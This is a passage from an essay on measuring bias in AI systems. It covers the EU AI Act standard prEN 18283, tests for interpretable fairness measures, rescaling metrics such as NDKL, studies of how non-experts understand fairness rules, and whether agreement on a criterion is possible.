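CEN and CENELEC are writing a harmonised standard on bias, prEN 18283. They circulated a working draft in March 2026 and gave interested parties five weeks to respond, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) proposed more guidance on reducing bias. Germany's standards institute lists a draft dated November 2026, titled *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*.

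According to the institute's summary, the draft's scope includes bias that a system's provider and deployer don't want, judged by their own specification of the system. The scope doesn't specify a measure of bias, and it gives companies considerable influence over what counts as a problem. A lender might regard a gap in loan sizes as a correct reflection of risk even if an applicant regards it as discrimination. The Act still requires companies to look for illegal discrimination, however they specify their systems, but much of the disagreement about fairness concerns gaps whose legality is unclear.

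The AI Act standards are behind schedule. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key drafts could skip the usual final vote if the vote after public consultation is positive, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). They also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the texts. This gives outsiders fewer chances to object to a choice of measures. Adrian Byrne, who contributes to the bias standard, describes a "current lack of detail" about how to detect and reduce unwanted bias.

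### Should standards bodies make this choice?

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the AI Act hands difficult moral questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. A standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer these questions itself, but if it waits for everyone involved to agree, it may never finish. A vague standard gives companies little guidance, but a very specific one may not suit the many uses of AI. Mittelstadt adds that manufacturers play the central role in standards bodies, while civil society groups often lack the money and staff to take part and may attend only as observers.

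There are good reasons not to prescribe one measure for every system. Independence may suit the distribution of job adverts, but it would be harmful for payments meant to cover patients' medical costs. Technical experts can also revise a standard more easily than legislators can revise a law. Davis and Schmidt accept that standards have such advantages and that it is easier to criticise the arrangement than to find a better one within the Act.

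A standard could be flexible without leaving every choice to the company being tested. It could prescribe different measures for different uses, as the assessors' standard does for property taxes. If lenders chose their own measures and tolerances, two of them could test similar loan models differently and both report success. Their customers would have no way to tell which lender treats groups more equally.

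## What an interpretable criterion requires, and whether agreement is possible

If two lenders published fairness scores, their customers could compare them only if they understood what the scores meant. A fairness measure has to pass five tests to be interpretable in that sense:

1. Its best and worst scores are known, and real systems can reach them.
2. Its unit means something, such as people, dollars or kilometres.
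3. A gap of a given size implies a harm that someone can state, including who suffers it.
4. Someone can give a reason for setting the limit at one value and not another.
5. People without statistical training read it correctly.

Here is how one measure from each type of problem does:

| Measure | Reachable best and worst | Unit | Stated harm | Justified limit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
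| Yes or no: gap in approval rates | Yes | People per 100 | Yes, if everyone wants a yes | Partly: the four-fifths rule limits the ratio, by convention | Mixed results |
| Several classes: largest gap in any error rate | Yes | People per 100 | No, it could be any error | No | Unknown |
| Number: gap in average signed error | Best only, as errors have no upper limit | Dollars, for a loan | Yes, once the use of the prediction is known | Possible, in money | Unknown |
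| Ranking: ratio of average exposure | Depends on the list and the attention curve | Share of assumed attention | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Clustering: balance | Depends on the group sizes | Members of one group per member of the other | No | No | Unknown |

The signed error does almost as well on the five tests as the approval gap, so a measure can be interpretable even when predictions are numerical. But a measure can pass all five tests and still be the wrong one. For example, a gap in average payments is easy to understand, but closing it would be a mistake if the payments are meant to cover the costs of illness.

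### Scores that never reach 0 or 1

Many measures fail the first test. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) draws on their earlier studies of recommender systems to describe a measure that in theory runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but in practice can only give scores from 0.3 to 0.6. A score of 0.5 looks middling but is close to the worst possible.

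A measure that runs from 0 to 1 can easily have endpoints that no set of recommendations can reach. Suppose a job site has 1,000 vacancies and shows five to each of 100 users. That makes 500 places, so at least half the vacancies never appear, and a measure that equals 0 only when all vacancies appear equally often can't reach 0. If each user has to see five different vacancies, one vacancy can fill at most 100 of the 500 places, so a measure that equals 1 only when one vacancy fills them all can't reach 1.

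A measure's scores can also fall within a small part of its range. Rampisela's thesis mentions two measures with the same theoretical range, on which 0 is fairest. For the same set of systems, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1. A company that reported only the first would make its systems look fair. Some measures give scores close to 0 however unequal the recommendations are, which Rampisela and colleagues say creates an illusion of fairness.

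Their main correction is to rescale each measure by the scores it can actually reach:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{fairest reachable score}}{\text{least fair reachable score}-\text{fairest reachable score}}.$$

They also redefine formulas that would otherwise divide by zero. Some measures can't be rescaled because nobody has a formula for their extreme scores.

Most of this research is about fairness to individual items, and it leaves out measures for groups of items. But group measures can have the same defect. An example is the measure that Geyik and colleagues proposed for whole lists at LinkedIn, known as NDKL:

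$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,d_{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D).$$

Here $D_i$ is the group shares in the first $i$ places, $D$ is the shares in the whole list, $d_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of shares are, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. It is meant to be zero for a fair list. But the first place always goes to one person, who can't be half man and half woman, so the score is always above zero. For the six job applicants from the section on ranking, using natural logarithms in $d_{KL}$, it works out as follows:

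| Order of men (M) and women (W) | NDKL | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| M W M W M W | 0.22 | 0 |
| M M W W M W | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| M M M W W W | 0.47 | 1 |

A score of 0.47 is the worst possible for the last list, but an employer could read it as about halfway to the worst case. The correction fixes that, but the corrected score still has no unit, and 0.54 doesn't mean 54% of the harm. The range of possible scores also changes with the length of the list. With ten men and ten women, the lowest possible score is about 0.10, so a raw score of 0.22 is the best possible for six applicants but not for 20.

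Unreachable endpoints also make scores hard to compare. In an example from Rampisela's thesis, a recommender system served one group of 11 users and another of 901. Average recommendation quality was 0.546 in the first group and 0.471 in the second. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across all individuals. The similar group averages therefore hid large differences between people. However, a Gini index of two numbers can't exceed 0.5, while for 912 people it can get very close to 1. Doubling the first figure to allow for this gives 0.074, which narrows the gap slightly but is still far below 0.446.

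Rampisela and colleagues suggest five questions about any new measure: which inputs make it impossible to calculate, what its range is and how to read it, which inputs give the best and worst scores, how sensitive it is, and whether it repeats an existing measure. A measure with good answers would pass the first test, but those answers wouldn't establish what harm a score implies or where to set a limit.

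### Do people understand fairness measures?

The evidence on the fifth test comes mostly from yes-or-no decisions. For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues explained fairness criteria to members of the US public as rules that a hiring manager had to follow, then asked nine questions about what the rules allowed. In the first survey, which covered only demographic parity, 147 people averaged 6.2 correct answers.

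A second survey, of 349 people, gave each participant one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions that equalize a single error rate. The average score was 53%, which guessing could have come close to because most of the questions had only two possible answers. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. How well people thought they understood the rule was unrelated to their score.

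The hardest rule required equal false negative rates, meaning that a company should turn down the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Participants scored 11 points lower on it than on demographic parity, and several couldn't see why a company would turn down qualified people at all. The rule is mathematically identical to equal opportunity, which requires giving offers to the same share of qualified men and qualified women, so the wording may have caused some of the difficulty. The comparison is also rough, because Saha and colleagues dropped questions that didn't work well, leaving only four for this rule and seven or eight for the others.

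People who understood a rule less well tended to dislike it slightly less. If that holds more widely, a lack of complaints about a fairness measure is poor evidence that people accept it.

Newer tools let people explore the measures themselves, but this seems to help only a little. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard called FairAware for a system that either suggests a vacancy to a job seeker or doesn't. It shows two group measures, one of them the impact ratio, and two measures of whether similar individuals get similar results, and combines all four into an overall score with weights that the user can change. In a test with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, the median score for understanding was 39.6% before using the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards.

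Most of that test was about the overall score, so it doesn't show how well people would understand a single selection rate. But 42 of the 70 people correctly named the worst-off group for an attribute they had chosen. Only the time they spent on the tasks, not their test scores, predicted who would succeed. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can spot the worst-off group on a screen without understanding what the measures mean. People who were already more familiar with fairness measures felt more confident, but their understanding was hardly better.

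Even specialists can misinterpret a fairness measure. A higher impact ratio is fairer, but the FairAware paper gives the belief that a high ratio means fairness as an example of a possible misunderstanding.

For rankings, researchers have mostly studied which measures match people's sense of fairness, not whether people understand the measures. Two studies by overlapping teams compared NDKL with a pairwise measure called ARP. For two groups, ARP is the difference between the shares of mixed pairs in which each group's member ranks higher. If the six applicants alternate, starting with a man, the man ranks higher in six of the nine mixed pairs and the woman in three, so ARP is 0.33.

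*Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) showed 480 people ranked lists for distributing scholarships among eight students. The measures can differ sharply on the same list, and one list in the study scored 0 on ARP and 0.67 on NDKL. The paper seems to have adjusted the NDKL scale, since some of its lists score exactly 0. Participants leaned towards NDKL, but above all they preferred rankings that followed the students' grades.

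A year later, Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues found the opposite in *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*. They showed 224 people pairs of lists of yellow and purple candidates and asked which list was fairer. ARP fitted people's judgments better, and judgments were more consistent for lists of 100 than for lists of 20. This second study had no grades or money, so participants could judge only the pattern of colours. The two results may not contradict each other, but they suggest that the measure people find natural depends on what else they can see.

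Displaying a measure can also change people's decisions. Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023), in *Help or Hinder*, asked 200 people to combine several rankings of students into one fair ranking. Half of them used software that displayed fairness measures and could generate fairer rankings, and their decisions shifted towards rankings that scored well on those measures. This is useful if the measures are good, but the software will lead people to worse decisions just as effectively if they are not.

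In *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and Burke (2021) interviewed users of recommender systems about fairness. They note that users often expect recommendations to serve only their own tastes. None of these studies covers multi-class prediction, regression or clustering.

### One measure of dependence for every problem

One approach is to use a single general measure of statistical dependence for every kind of output. Independence, separation and sufficiency each require two variables to be unrelated, possibly after accounting for a third. Some measures of dependence are zero exactly when this holds, whether the variables are classes, numbers or cluster labels. Benger and Ligett's deviations and the MIFair framework both build on this idea.

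The best-known such measure is mutual information. For independence it is

$$I(\hat{Y};A)=\sum_{\hat{y},a}P(\hat{y},a)\,\log_2\frac{P(\hat{y},a)}{P(\hat{y})\,P(a)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum over predictions if they are continuous. Each term compares how often a prediction and a group occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Another option is maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation anyone can get by turning the predictions and the groups into numbers in whatever way they like:

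$$\rho^{*}(\hat{Y},A)=\max_{f,g}\ \text{corr}\big(f(\hat{Y}),\,g(A)\big).$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and because $f$ can be any function, it picks up patterns that ordinary correlation misses. For example, it would detect a difference in spread between two groups of job candidates with the same average score.

Here are both measures for three examples from earlier sections, with two groups of equal size in each:

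| System | Mutual information, in bits | Maximal correlation | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank approves 45% of group a and 24% of group b | 0.036 | 0.22 | Group b gets about half as many loans |
| Four credit tiers, with shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% | 0.029 | 0.20 | Unclear which group is better off |
| Two clinics, each next to all the patients of one group | 1 | 1 | Nobody has to travel |

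The clinics get the worst possible score although they harm nobody, at least if it doesn't matter which patients share a clinic. The bank's mutual information is 28 times lower than theirs. The credit tiers score almost as badly as the bank, but nobody can say which group they disadvantage. If the bank swapped its treatment of the two groups, its scores would stay the same.

Mutual information is measured in bits, which mean nothing to a borrower. The bank's score is 0.036 bits, or 0.22 if maximal correlation is reported instead, and neither figure shows whether the gap is acceptable. The highest possible mutual information also depends on the group sizes. It is 1 bit for two equal groups but only 0.29 bits if one group is 5% of the population, so even a system that treated the minority completely differently would get a score that looks low. Dividing by this maximum solves the group-size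 problem, but the result still means nothing to a borrower and doesn't show whether the gap is acceptable.

A general measure such as mutual information doesn't settle which criterion to use either. Given the true outcome, the bank's approvals carry no information about the group, so the mutual information for separation is exactly zero, but by the same measure the bank fails independence and sufficiency. For numerical outcomes, the result can also depend heavily on how an auditor estimates the measure.

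General measures are still useful to engineers, who need a single quantity for a training procedure to reduce. They can also help detect possible disparities. If the mutual information is clearly above zero, someone should examine the underlying rates or amounts, which the public needs to see.

### A shared vocabulary without an agreed choice

In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) wrote only about classification and found "no clear agreement on which definition to apply" in each situation. Their finding conflicts with what researchers often say, which is that yes-or-no decisions have a consensus that other kinds of problem lack.

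They trained an ordinary classifier on German data about 1,000 loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Of 13 statistical definitions, the classifier met five, failed six and partly met two. These are four of them:

| What has to be equal | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to be good borrowers | 81% | 75% | Fails |
| The same share, among people with similar credit amount, credit history, job and age | 46% | 49% | Meets it |
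| Share of "good" predictions that are right | 73% | 74% | Meets it |
| Share of bad borrowers predicted to be good | 70% | 55% | Fails |

The verdicts also depend on a cutoff that nobody set in advance. Verma and Rubin treat a gap of three points as minor and a gap of six as a failure. Under the four-fifths rule, the first row would pass easily, with a ratio of 0.93.

Public opinion doesn't settle which criterion to use. Shrestha and colleagues summarize earlier surveys in which people preferred demographic parity in one, equalized odds for predicting child maltreatment in another, and loans divided in proportion to applicants' quality in a third. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), a survey in four countries, found that preferences depend on where people live. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) turned the principles behind common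 measures into statements people could agree or disagree with, and showed that the measures people favour can conflict.

Specialists share a vocabulary for fairness in yes-or-no decisions. Each definition has several names, and Verma and Rubin list four for demographic parity alone, but specialists can translate between them because most of the statistical definitions come from the same small confusion matrix. This also makes disagreements clear. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides could state exactly which rates they were comparing, and a theorem explained why both could be right.

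Researchers agree less on how to define fairness for problems beyond yes-or-no classification, though the extent varies by problem. Multi-class prediction has settled formulas for independence, separation and sufficiency, but the same name can also refer to several weaker conditions. In regression, both independence and separation have accepted definitions, but nobody can measure separation reliably. Rankings have dozens of measures that rest on different assumptions about attention. In clustering, researchers disagree on whether fairness concerns who is in a cluster or how far they are from its centre.

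Multi-class prediction, regression, ranking and clustering also lack an agreed fairness criterion, but so do yes-or-no decisions. A better vocabulary is therefore a more realistic goal than agreement on a criterion. With one, two people who disagreed about a credit-tier system could tell whether they disagreed about the facts, the formula or what is fair.

### How software keeps the gap open

Software widens the gap between yes-or-no decisions and other problems. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *FAIRMETRICS*, present a free package for the programming language R that calculates ten fairness measures with margins of error. It accepts only yes-or-no outcomes and two groups. They explain that this is standard practice, that many high-stakes decisions are of this kind, and that there is no clear consensus on how to evaluate more than two groups. These are sensible reasons for a small package,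 but standard practice is unlikely to change if every package follows it.

A lender with four credit tiers must merge them into two to use such a package, and auditing one class against the rest can miss disparities. The lender would then naturally report the kind of figure the package produces, which makes that figure more familiar to regulators and to the next programmer. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people without technical training assess fairness, observes that assessment tools typically offer only common measures shaped by the habits of AI experts. The research on understanding is limited in the same way, since FairAware's measures also need a yes-or-no decision.

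Using software doesn't settle the choice of measure either. The example that comes with the R package predicts which patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days. Six of the ten measures show a statistically significant difference between women and men. The model flags 17% of women and 8% of men as likely to die, and it misses 38% of the deaths among women and 62% among men. Which sex is worse off depends on how doctors use the flag, and the package has no data on that. If doctors give flagged patients extra care, men have the stronger complaint, because the model misses a larger share of their deaths. If doctors use the flag to decide when to stop treatment, women have more to fear, because the model wrongly flags 8% of surviving women, compared with 3% of surviving men.

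### Where agreement could come from

One proposal is to derive every measure from independence, separation and sufficiency, as Grazioso and colleagues do for multi-class prediction. *Fairness Metrics Ontology* (McGuinness, Powers and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach in a machine-readable dictionary. It covers classification, regression and clustering, but not ranking, and separates each notion of fairness from the measures used to test it. Suitable software can use the dictionary to infer from a model's test results which notions the model satisfies.

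A dictionary like this would help with vocabulary, but it also shows how much the three criteria leave open. For regression, it defines equal opportunity as an equal chance, in every group, that the prediction is higher than the true outcome. This definition is easy to understand but quite far from the original idea, because it doesn't single out people with a favourable outcome. It also treats a loan estimate that is $10 too high the same as one that is $10,000 too high. For clusters, the dictionary lists both equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to the population, which are the same only if the groups are equal in size.

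Others would start from the system's purpose. Bian and You report that colleagues and reviewers told them that mathematical correctness matters far more than social considerations, and that the latter aren't a computer scientist's job. They strongly disagree, because a formula can be consistent and still miss what matters to society. *EARN Fairness* (2024) proposes explaining measures to the people affected, who then state their preferences and negotiate. This approach lets a hospital and a bank reach different answers for good reasons.

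The comprehension studies are a problem for this approach because people who misunderstand the measures may negotiate a result that none of them would want. Verheyden and colleagues therefore suggest a short test of understanding before people's opinions count. But Saha and colleagues, who expect biased systems to do the most damage to people who are already marginalized, found in their survey that people with less education understood the rules less well. A test could therefore exclude those with the most at stake. It seems better to ask people which outcomes they find acceptable, for example how many more missed emergencies in one group would be too many, and let specialists find a measure that matches.

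A third position is to judge systems by how they affect people's welfare instead of by statistical criteria, as Dickerson and colleagues propose for clustering. This approach meets the test of stated harm by design and applies to any output. But someone has to decide what each outcome is worth, and people who disagree about criteria will often disagree about that too.

Legislators and regulators can also choose the measure themselves. New York's rule shows that they can make everybody report the same figure, but also that the figure may be a poor one. People can still disagree about whether the required measure is fair, even after a law makes clear what companies have to do.

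These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The three criteria provide formulas, the purpose of the system narrows them down, a view of welfare determines how much each gap matters, and the law determines who has to comply. Some disagreement would still remain. If one person thinks that loans should go to groups in proportion to their size and another thinks that only the chance of repayment should count, a clearer measure will only show them how much they disagree.

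Agreement on a single criterion for all problems therefore looks very unlikely, since people haven't agreed on one even for loans. Agreement on a measure for one specific use is much more plausible when people already agree on the goal, as they do for property tax. Hospital triage may be another such case and is worth studying. Few people would defend a system that sends one group's emergency patients to routine care more often than another's. The share of emergency patients sent to routine care also has a clear unit, and it is obvious who is harmed. People would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, but hospitals already make similar decisions when they set targets for waiting times.
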